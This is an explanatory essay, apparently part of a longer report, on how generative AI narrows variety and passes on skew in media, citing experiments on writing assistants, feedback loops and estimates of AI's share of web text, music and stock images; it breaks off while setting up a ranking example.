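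*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants invented a toy from a brick and a fan, either with ChatGPT or without AI. Every idea produced without AI was unique. With ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Because the experiment used only one chatbot, it shows that one model narrowed the range of ideas, but not that different models produce similar ideas.

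For river metaphors, pooling 15 models plainly didn't restore the variety. For the gender of people in pictures, the audits found models leaning in opposite directions. Sharpening may explain both results. Suppose two models learned slightly different probabilities for metaphors about time:

| | River | Weaver | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as learned | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B, as learned | 45% | 25% | 30% |
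| Model A, at g = 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Model B, at g = 5 | 84% | 4% | 11% |

The river came first in both models, and sharpening made it dominant. But if one image model learned 55% men for some job and another learned 45%, at g = 5 they show 73% and 27%, so a 10-point difference becomes 46 points. Sharpening makes models more alike when they agree on what is most common, and less alike when they are on opposite sides of an even split. Pooling would then help more with a close gender split than with a favourite metaphor or plot.

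Different models probably treat the same things as most common because of their training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use the same data sources, or that text written by one company's model may end up in another's training data. They add that the causes remain unclear because companies keep the details of their training secret. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, point out that training data overrepresent dominant languages and ideologies, and that training further amplifies frequent patterns. The patterns that models share may therefore favour those languages and ideologies.

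Tuning is the other likely reason that different models favour similar answers. The raters in the typicality test favoured answers to which both Llama, an American model, and GLM, a Chinese one, had assigned a high probability. If developers tune different base models on ratings like these, they will push the models toward many of the same answers.

Models also share biases when they label text. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) had several language models label texts for qualities such as rationality. The models agreed with each other more than with human labellers, and choosing the model that scored best against the human labels did not reduce the bias. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave very similar proportions of each label to Bengali social media posts, with about 65% of the sentiment labels "neutral". Many of those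 posts may really be neutral, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared bias.

### When two models feed each other

A model's skew can accumulate without any retraining if each output becomes the next prompt. Hintze and colleagues tested this by connecting two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA described the picture in 50 words or fewer, and the description became the next prompt. They started from 100 prompts chosen to be very different and ran each one at seven temperatures, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

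One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions from all the runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". The size of the change between rounds stabilised after about 20 rounds.

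A loop can lead most runs to a stock motif even if the bias in each round is small. Suppose an ordinary scene has a 3% chance per round of turning into a stock motif, and a stock motif has a 0.5% chance of turning back. After 100 rounds, 83% of the runs will show a stock motif, though a few of these will later return to an ordinary scene.

The number 12 is only a rough count of the motifs, because it depends on the sorting method as well as the pictures. The method puts every description into some group, and a few of the groups are as broad as "sports and action imagery". When Hintze and colleagues sorted the runs at each temperature separately, they needed about 15 to 20 groups, yet the full set can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The instruction to LLaVA to describe pictures "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have had some influence, because such terms suit a stormy lighthouse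 better than a man at a desk.

The main models were open ones from 2023, much weaker than current systems. Hintze and colleagues repeated the test with every combination of four image generators and four describers. The runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures, though all the models were of roughly the same generation. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator. That suggests much of the drift happens when a picture is described in 50 words, and a better describer might preserve more of the content.

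The stable endings may not be permanent. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, pictures sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, though Hintze and colleagues did not study these runs systematically. A switch from, say, a lighthouse to a cathedral doesn't restore the variety of the starting prompts.

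Two other loop experiments seem to conflict on whether a single run converges. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports rapid convergence, with most consecutive images scoring above 0.75 in similarity from the second round onward. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no convergence within 40 rounds, although the pictures drifted away from their starting point. The variety of images in a population, however, depends on whether different runs end with similar pictures, which Hintze's experiment tested most directly.

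No one chose or prompted anything between the rounds, unlike in most people's use of image generators. But human choice doesn't necessarily prevent the drift. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of 130,882 chains of remixes on Artbreeder, a website where users remix each other's generated images. The chains drifted toward common themes. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, even though novel ones led to more popular remixes.

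### The argument that AI can renew variety

*A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) takes the opposing view that a model can reduce variety within a field while increasing it overall. Research shows that influential ideas often combine material from distant fields, which jargon usually keeps apart. A language model removes much of the jargon by restating everything in the same plain style, which makes each field's writing more uniform but easier for outsiders to use. In Ghafouri's example, a city planner asks a model to explain fungal networks as if they were a transit system, and gets ideas about backup routes.

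Ghafouri argues that this depends on what users do. Those who accept the first answer contribute to the sameness, while those who question, select and recombine can add something new. The arithmetic supports such a condition. The variance in a population's output comes from differences between what people ask for and differences between the answers to any one request. Suppose each source supplies half of the variance, and a model removes 80% of the second. The total falls by 40%, and the variance in what people ask for would have to rise by 80% to make up for it. A model that makes unfamiliar fields accessible could conceivably achieve this for some users, but probably not for people who all want a bedtime story.

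Most of Ghafouri's evidence is indirect. A study of 87 million papers found that AI-related research spreads easily to other disciplines and gains extra citations there, but this is weak evidence of what happens when people write with AI. Ghafouri also cites more relevant experiments, in which teams of people and AI produced work that raters found more creative than that of human-only groups, because it connected more remote ideas. However, outputs can be individually more creative and still be more alike, as the toy experiment suggests.

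The best evidence that variety can be renewed comes from an experiment that tracked it over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), members of a network repeatedly selected and rewrote each other's stories. AI-only networks started with the most varied stories, but their variety declined. Mixed networks of people and AI started with less variety but eventually had more than the AI-only networks. Youngblood and colleagues report that putting GPT and Claude in the same network also helped, but only partly.

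Reviewers disagree on why the mixture worked. Youngblood and colleagues say that the AI supplied new material while people preserved characters and storylines. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites the same experiment for the reverse, with people supplying the novelty and AI the continuity. The original study credits GPT with novel and divergent stories, which fits the first account better. The difference matters in practice because it determines whether people help by keeping what they were given or by departing from it.

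Ghafouri also cites a simulation in which AI agents made uniform content more varied and diverse content less varied. If that holds outside the simulation, a model could add variety to a narrow collection, such as a company's stock photos, while narrowing the much more varied mix of pictures and text that the public sees.

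## How much of the skew users pass on

Users can reword a request, pick a different picture or rewrite a paragraph before anyone else sees the result, so they may pass on only part of a model's directional bias. If a model shows 55% men where its users would have chosen 50%, and the pictures they use show 53%, they have passed on three of the five extra percentage points, a pass-through of 60%.

### A model of effort and taste

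Castro and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, place each user's taste on a single scale, such as the political leaning a journalist wants for an article. Tastes follow a bell curve. In the basic version the AI knows this curve perfectly, and its default output is the average taste. A journalist who wants something else sends a signal, which stands for everything they do to get their preference across, from longer prompts to edits. The signal is centred on their true taste but contains some error, which they can reduce with more effort. The AI returns a weighted average:

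output = k × signal + (1 − k) × default

k = σ² / (σ² + u²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tastes the AI expects, and *u* is the standard deviation of the signal's error. If the signal is vague, *u* is large, so *k* is close to 0 and the output stays near the default.

The effort of steering is λ/2 × ln(1 / (1 − k)), where λ sets how hard steering is. Each halving of the default's weight takes the same effort, about 0.35 × λ, so removing the default entirely would take infinite effort. Users choose the signal that minimises the sum of this effort and the expected squared distance between the output and their taste. They can also work without the AI, which gives them exactly what they want but takes a fixed effort, Γ.

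This sorts users into three groups. With λ, σ and Γ all set to 1, the formulas give these shares:

| Distance from the average taste | Share of users | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.87 standard deviations | 61% | Accept the default |
| 0.87 to 1.45 | 24% | Steer the AI |
| Above 1.45 | 15% | Work without the AI |

The shares depend heavily on the assumed costs. If Γ is 1.4, as in one of Castro and colleagues' illustrations, fewer than one user in 10,000 works alone. The users whose outputs are furthest from their tastes are the most unusual members of the first group, because more ordinary users are close to the default anyway and slightly more unusual ones gain enough from steering to do it.

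When everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than the users' tastes, and more variety is lost the harder the AI is to steer (Theorem 1 in the paper). With λ and σ at 1, the variance of the outputs is about 53% of the variance of the tastes. This happens even though the AI in the theory makes the best possible guess from each signal. Real models that overrepresent majority tastes would presumably narrow the outputs further. If people can work alone, some variety returns when steering is very hard, because the users with the most unusual tastes stop using the AI.

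Under Theorem 2, if an AI's default is off-centre, the average output is off-centre by at most the same amount. The population's bias falls to zero as the effort of either steering the AI or working without it falls to zero, and it approaches the AI's full bias as both come to take a great deal of effort. Castro and colleagues suggest that users may pass on much of the bias of the image generator Midjourney, which does a laborious task with limited interaction, and of the writing assistant Grammarly, which favours speed.

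### Why a small bias goes uncorrected

Suppose the default moves 0.1 standard deviations to the right. It is then closer to nearly half of the users and further from the rest, so the gains and losses almost cancel. If everyone accepted the default, the average squared mismatch would rise only from 1 to 1.01, while the average output would move by the full 0.1. A company that tracked only average user satisfaction could easily miss this shift.

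Few users have a reason to change whether they steer. When λ and σ are both 1 and everyone uses the AI, about 3% of users start steering because the default has moved away from them, and nearly as many stop because it has moved closer.

A simplified example with fixed shares shows how much of the bias gets through. The AI has a bias of 0.10, 60% of users accept the default, and the other 40% steer, giving their own taste a weight of 0.8 and the default 0.2. The average output shifts by

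0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.068

The pass-through is 68%, and nearly nine-tenths of the shift comes from the users who accept the default.

The simplification assumes that nobody reacts to the bias. In the full theory, when the default moves right, users on the left steer harder, while users on the right steer less and accept a default that is still less extreme than they are. Both reactions pull the average back, and with λ and σ at 1, users pass on only about 39% of a small bias. If they don't know about the bias and steer as though the default were still central, they pass on about 76%, so in this example failing to notice the bias has about the same effect as doubling it.

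### How far writers follow a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side. Judges then labelled each sentence, and the researchers scored it from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good).

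Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 towards its assigned side, so the two groups ended up 0.58 apart. About 86% of the full-sentence suggestions took the assigned side, which put the suggestions roughly 1.65 apart. This implies that users passed on about 35% of the skew. Including suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had already begun would raise the figure, because only 62% of those took the assigned side.

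Writers who spent more time on the task followed the assistant less, as the theory predicts. By the same calculation, the pass-through was about 46% for those who finished in under 160 seconds and 24% for those who took four to six minutes. But the writers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have cared more about the topic.

Most participants missed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. A skew of a few points would surely be much harder to notice than that of an assistant that argues one side 86% of the time.

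Newer models change how a text comes across even without hidden instructions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, mostly minor ones, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

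Readers rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing how the paragraphs were written. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure, so using several of them would not cancel these shifts.

The experiment also varied how much the AI knew about each writer's view:

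| What the AI received | Average change across 20 scales |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement from 0 to 100 | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| A full paragraph to improve | 6.0 points |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | 4.8 points |

More information reduced the change, as expected from the theory. But 46% of the change remained even when writers gave the AI a full paragraph of at least 100 words, which is about as much information as anyone is likely to give. Some of the remaining change was welcome, since the scales include clarity and writers were happy for the AI to make them clearer, but most did not want it to make them look more extreme.

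Users whose tastes lie far from a model's default probably have to work harder to get what they want. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* tested this with culture in a small 2024 experiment. Sixty people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short texts, including one about their favourite food and one about a festival, and about half of each group saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Users could still steer the model, which offered Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context.

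Nevertheless, AI suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts, compared with 42% in the Americans'. If distance from the default were the only factor, the Indian participants would have used the suggestions less. One likely explanation is that suggestions save more effort for people writing in a second language, and in the theory people rely more on AI when working alone is harder. If so, pass-through would be highest among some of the people the default fits worst.

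In the experiment, Indian participants also modified suggestions in more of their tasks, 63.5% against 59.4%, a difference reported as statistically significant. But the significance test treated 100 random resamples of each group as independent data, which makes almost any gap look significant. The resamples varied by 4 to 5 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

### Whether assisted writing becomes more alike

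The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). The researchers asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no AI. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel than those written without AI.

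The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Their similarity scores were higher by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages don't mean that a tenth of the variety disappeared.

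Later experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends on which part of the work people give to the AI. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for stars vanishing from the sky. Variety fell most when the final text was the AI's own answer, as if users had copied it. It fell less when people edited an AI draft or the AI finished a human one. When the AI gave only ideas and people did the writing, the stories were slightly less varied than those written without AI, but the hypotheses were more varied.

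*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, seems to suggest the opposite. Variety fell mainly where the AI supplied the ideas. The tasks may explain the difference. A metaphor is little more than its idea, whereas someone who gets an idea for a story still has to choose the characters, events and words. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could also ask for new ideas at any time, so they didn't all start from the same one.

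The share of people who use the AI matters too, and its effect on variety isn't a straight line. Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen texts. If a fraction *x* of people use the AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* between two AI-assisted texts, and *M* between one of each. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65. When a quarter of people use the AI, variety is 0.61, slightly higher than without it. When everyone does, it is 0.40. A population could therefore see no narrowing at first and a lot of it later, with no change in the AI. Nguyen and colleagues did find peaks at partial adoption in several settings where the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas. They calculated the effect of adoption by mixing texts from separate groups, so nobody in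 the experiment chose whether to use the AI.

Other experiments also found less narrowing when people didn't all get the same help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, found that essays written with a pair of specialised assistants contained more varied ideas than essays written with a single general one. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten AI personas. It concludes that the narrowing may come from giving everyone the same assistant, and that generative AI alone may not cause it. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, the mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human-only ones and gained more over the rounds.

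All these comparisons need a group that works without AI, and such groups are getting harder to find. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, on mathematics, only 315 of 614 recruits passed the checks for attention and authenticity. The researchers think automated agents are a likely reason so many failed. If a model wrote some of the "human" stories in an experiment, the human baseline will probably look less varied than it should, and the experiment will understate the narrowing.

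### What the theory leaves out

Castro and colleagues assume that users know the AI's default and can predict how far it will miss their taste. Jakesch's participants couldn't, which suggests using the higher pass-through for unaware users. Telling people about the bias may not lower the pass-through much. Röttger and colleagues repeated their experiment with 669 new writers and warned some of them about AI's biases, such as its tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

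The theory also assumes that people who work alone get exactly what they want, but among Röttger's writers who preferred the AI version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. If they were right, part of the measured change comes from the AI expressing the writer's opinion more accurately, and users pass on less unwanted bias than the measurement suggests. But reading a confident, well-written version of their opinion may have changed what they thought their opinion was.

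Users' tastes can move towards the AI's position, although the theory treats them as fixed. In Jakesch's experiment, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant later said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, attitudes on topics such as the death penalty moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, so counting accepted words can miss part of the effect.

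In the fixed-share example, adjusting for this makes little difference. If everyone's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the biased default, the average taste shifts by 0.01 and the remaining bias is 0.09. The average output shifts by 0.01 + 0.68 × 0.09 ≈ 0.071, up from 0.068. A change in taste could matter more over time, because people may carry it into what they write without the AI. It could also compound if developers train later models on the results. Castro and colleagues study this loop separately, with tastes held fixed.

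Finally, some generated media reach the public without anyone reviewing them. When a shop posts thousands of generated product descriptions, nobody compares each one with their own taste, so all of the bias passes through. If 30% of the outputs in the example went out this way and people handled the rest as before, the average shift would be 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.068 ≈ 0.078, a pass-through of 78%. Unreviewed publishing also takes people with unusual tastes out of the process, and in the theory they keep the outputs varied by steering hard or working alone.

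## How much of what people see is generated

A generated blog post may have no readers, while one generated picture in a national advertisement reaches millions of people. Most published figures still give AI's share of the media produced rather than its share of what people see, because items are much easier to count than views.

To estimate the share of production, researchers take a random sample of items and work out which ones are AI-generated. They also have to decide whether to sample only new items or everything available, which includes many years of older work. To estimate the share of exposure, they need to sample views, for example from a platform's logs, or weight each item by how often people see it. If a fraction *s* of a collection is AI-generated, and each of those items gets on average *v* times as many views as the others, then

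share of exposure = s × v / (s × v + 1 − s)

If half of a collection is AI-generated but those items get a tenth as many views as the rest, they make up 9% of what people see.

### Music, where one company publishes both shares

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has a tool that detects the output of popular music generators. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer was receiving 10,000 a day in January 2025 and over 50,000 that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025).

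The 1–3% share of streams overstates how much generated music people choose to hear. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts that determine royalties. If the same was true in 2026, genuine plays of generated music made up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The gap between generated tracks' share of uploads and their share of streams doesn't show how much less popular they are, because uploads are all new and streams include decades of older music. Suppose 2% of streams go to generated tracks. If those tracks were half of the catalogue, they would average about a fiftieth as many plays each as human-made ones. If they were a tenth, they would average nearly a fifth as many. Deezer also causes some of the gap by keeping generated tracks out of its recommendations.

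Listeners can't reliably report how much generated music they hear. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% couldn't tell two generated songs from a real one in a blind test.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Text is harder to count, because no company sees all of it, and researchers have to rely on programs that detect AI writing. These detectors wrongly flag some human text and miss some AI text. If *p* is the true share of AI text, *d* the fraction of AI text that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags, then

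share flagged = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the error rates of Open Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. They used 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. Hardly any web text from before 2022 came from a language model, so they treated flags on pages from that period as mistakes. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. It caught about 73% of English test texts known to be AI-generated, but only 36% of those in other languages.

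Suppose 30% of English pages and 30% of the bilingual pages are AI-generated. With these error rates, the detector flags about 25% of the English pages, which the formula corrects to 30%, and about 42% of the bilingual pages. Someone who compared the raw figures would wrongly conclude that AI text was much more common on bilingual pages.

The full calculation estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together, lets the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site, and allows the detector's accuracy to change once after 2021. Visokay and colleagues conclude that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

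The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. A rise in flags can mean that AI text has spread or that the detector is flagging more human text, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from AI. The data can't fully separate the two. Assuming the detector's accuracy never changed gives an estimate of 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead of changing once. The estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the data couldn't show which version was better.

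They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but it provided little independent support. In the latest snapshots, it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged. They explain this in their model by assuming that Binoculars misses most AI text on the web, so the estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, provides better support for the general trend. It used detectors from three companies, and all three showed a similar rise in AI-written articles.

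### Why counts of AI text range from 9% to 50%

Two other counts use detectors from Pangram, the company behind Open Pangram. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked English-language web pages in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the US-based Pew Research Center. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 articles from the websites of 1,500 newspapers.

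| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

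Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. Nobody could have used ChatGPT to write pages published before its release in November 2022, and when Bestvater and colleagues excluded those pages, the share rose from 10% to 35%. The higher figure may not represent all recent pages, because Pew Research Center found publication dates on only about 10% to 15% of pages.

The age of pages can also explain why two findings about the trend seem to conflict. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has been rising faster than before, by about 8 percentage points a year. If a fifth of pages are new each year and half of the new ones are AI-written, the AI share of all pages will rise from 11% to 19% after one year and 25% after two. The measured rise is close to this, from about 11%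 in January 2025 to 24% in August 2026. If the AI share of new pages stays at 50%, the overall share should rise more slowly as it approaches that level.

The share of AI text also varies by the kind of page. Graphite counted only articles and "listicles", which many companies publish to attract visitors from search engines. Among newspapers, Russell and colleagues found more AI use in small local papers and in stories about weather and technology. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com sites contain AI text, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

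Graphite's figure is the highest even though its definition was stricter than the other studies'. Graphite generally counted an article only if most of it seemed to be AI-written, while the others also counted pages with smaller amounts of AI text or editing. A looser definition would have raised its figure further, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap.

Detector errors matter most when the share of AI-written articles is small. Graphite found that Pangram's commercial detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.4% of AI-written ones. If the same rates applied to newspapers, the true share of AI-written articles would be about 7% instead of 9%, while Graphite's own estimate of 50% would barely change. But Graphite's test for missed articles was easy, because the AI texts were unedited and came from one simple set of instructions.

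The difference between 10% and 33% for English pages is the hardest to explain, because both studies used Open Pangram and Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues, who estimated 10%, didn't correct for detection errors. Their detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. If it caught 73% of AI text, correcting for both kinds of error would raise their estimate only to about 13%.

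The choice of pages probably accounts for more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes login screens and pages that are mostly menus. They calculate that without this restriction, and without separating the main text from the rest of the page, the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. They say this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it. Pew's false-positive rate was lower, so it may also have used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. The 33% figure seems the better starting point for estimating what people read, because few people read login screens. However, part of the gap is still unexplained, which is a good reason not to rely on that figure too heavily.

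### From web pages to readers

AI text is less common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores each site by how much time someone would spend there if they followed links at random. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org, Vimeo and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5% did. The difference barely changed when they adjusted for language, length and type of site.

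The same scores allow a rough estimate of exposure. The top group has about 4% of pages but 30% of the random surfer's time, while the bottom group has 38% of pages and 21% of the time. The share of AI text rises steadily through the four groups in between. When each group is weighted by the surfer's time, AI text makes up roughly 16% to 21% of exposure, compared with 24% of pages. But real people don't follow links at random. They use search engines, return to favourite sites and ignore most of the web.

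Search results are closer to what people choose from. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector labelled 14% of all the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of the articles ranked first. The overall share is lower than the 50% among new articles, probably both because of ranking and because search results include older pages.

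Graphite reports that this detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% for first place to about 3%. These figures describe articles that Google displayed, and Graphite didn't measure how many people clicked on them.

Counts of web pages also leave out the text that people read in chatbots, all of which is generated. Bestvater and colleagues report that about half of US adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. Someone might read 5,000 words a day, including 500 words of chatbot answers. If 10% of the other 4,500 words were AI-generated, that person would read 950 generated words a day, or 19% of their reading. More than half of those 950 words would come from the chatbot.

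### Stock pictures

Before image generators, many of the pictures in advertisements, brochures and slides came from stock libraries, which license the same images to many customers. Pictures that suited many uses sold best, so photographers had a reason to make generic ones. Critics complained for years that the pictures were too alike, with the same handshakes, smiling office teams and women laughing over salads. Generated stock pictures therefore replace material that already lacked variety.

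Adobe Stock, one such library, accepts generated images. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*, the photo producer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million of them in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library. In April 2025 there were 313 million, alongside 342 million other images, so about 48% of the library was AI-generated. Adobe disputed the percentage but did not give another figure in its statement to PetaPixel.

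Kneschke's numbers imply that AI images made up an even larger share of the library's growth than of its total. If the 8.5 million AI images in May 2023 were 2.5% of the library, it also held about 331 million other images. Over the next two years, the number of other images grew by only about 10 million, while the number of AI images grew by more than 300 million, roughly 97% of the net growth. In May 2025, Adobe told contributors that it had introduced upload limits.

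The share seems to have levelled off since. In *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a volunteer put the share at about 48% in October 2025 and said that filtering out AI content left more than 434 million items. That is 92 million more than Kneschke's count of non-AI images six months earlier, too large an increase to be new photographs alone. The newer number may include videos and other file types, or AI images that contributors didn't label. In 2026, two users complained in the same thread that AI images were getting past the filter.

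It is much less clear how many of these pictures customers use. In a 2024 post, Adobe said that licences and contributors' earnings were growing, but it didn't separate AI images from the rest. If customers license an AI picture as often as any other, AI's share of downloads is also 48%. If they license it half as often, the share is 32%, and at a tenth as often it is 8%. A lower rate seems likely, because many of the new pictures are probably near-copies of one another. Contributors reported that Adobe was rejecting far more of their work, usually for being too similar to what it already had. Some customers also prefer to make their own pictures, including the person who started the forum thread, who had cancelled a trial subscription for that reason.

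Downloads would still be an imperfect measure of exposure, because one customer may show a picture to ten colleagues on a slide while another may put it on a billboard.

### How unevenly people view generated pictures

Most generated pictures probably reach almost nobody. *LatentStore* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites 24 billion images generated with Adobe's Firefly by mid-2025. That is more than 75 times the number of AI images in the Adobe Stock library, even though its contributors also use other generators, such as Midjourney.

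Views are very uneven, even among pictures that people choose to share. Wang and colleagues analysed about 2 billion views of 92 million images on Civitai, a website for sharing generated pictures, between April 2023 and March 2026. The top 1% of images received 39% of the views, while 69% of images had fewer than ten views. Images in the top 1% averaged about 870 views, compared with about 7 for those in the bottom 90%.

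The concentration of views on a few images can change both how much generated media people see and how skewed it is. Suppose 70% of the people in Civitai's top 1% of images are men, and the rest of the images are evenly balanced. Men then make up 50.2% of the people in the collection, but 57.8% of the people viewers see. An audit that weighted every image equally would miss almost all of this skew.

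### Social feeds and image search

None of these figures covers pictures and videos in social feeds or image search, which may be where most people encounter generated images. Visokay and colleagues studied only text, and they left out short texts such as individual comments and reviews because current detectors are unreliable on them. Common Crawl also can't reach posts that require a login. Graphite's search results include only articles. Nearly all the pictures on Civitai are generated, so it can't be used to estimate the share of generated pictures in a social feed.

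Researchers could measure the share of generated media in feeds by asking a representative group of users to record their screens, then running detectors with known error rates on the recordings. Counting AI labels would miss too much. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged, and found that 96.5% of the writers and 94% of the publishers hadn't disclosed any use of AI.

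Any estimate for pictures depends heavily on the missing number, which is the share of the pictures people see that are generated. If a model has a skew of 5 points and users pass on 60% of it, the overall skew in the pictures people see shifts by 0.15 points when that share is 5%, and by 1.5 points when it is 50%.

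## What search and recommendation do to the mix

Search engines, shops and social feeds show each user a tiny part of what exists. The program that chooses and orders the items, called a ranker, can therefore change what people see without anyone making a new picture or text. It can increase a skew by showing more of the items that lean one way, or reduce it by showing fewer. It can also change how much of what people see is AI-generated.

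### How a 52% majority can grow

Suppose a feed draws on a library in which 52% of the pictures of doctors show men. The example makes these assumptions:

- The library never changes, and at first the feed shows every picture equally often.
- Users who see a picture are 5% more likely to click it if it shows a man, for example 10.5% of the time instead of 10%.
- After each round, the developers retrain the ranker, which then divides views between men and women in the same proportion as the last round's clicks.
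- Users see only what the ranker shows them, their tastes stay the same, and there are enough clicks for chance not to matter.

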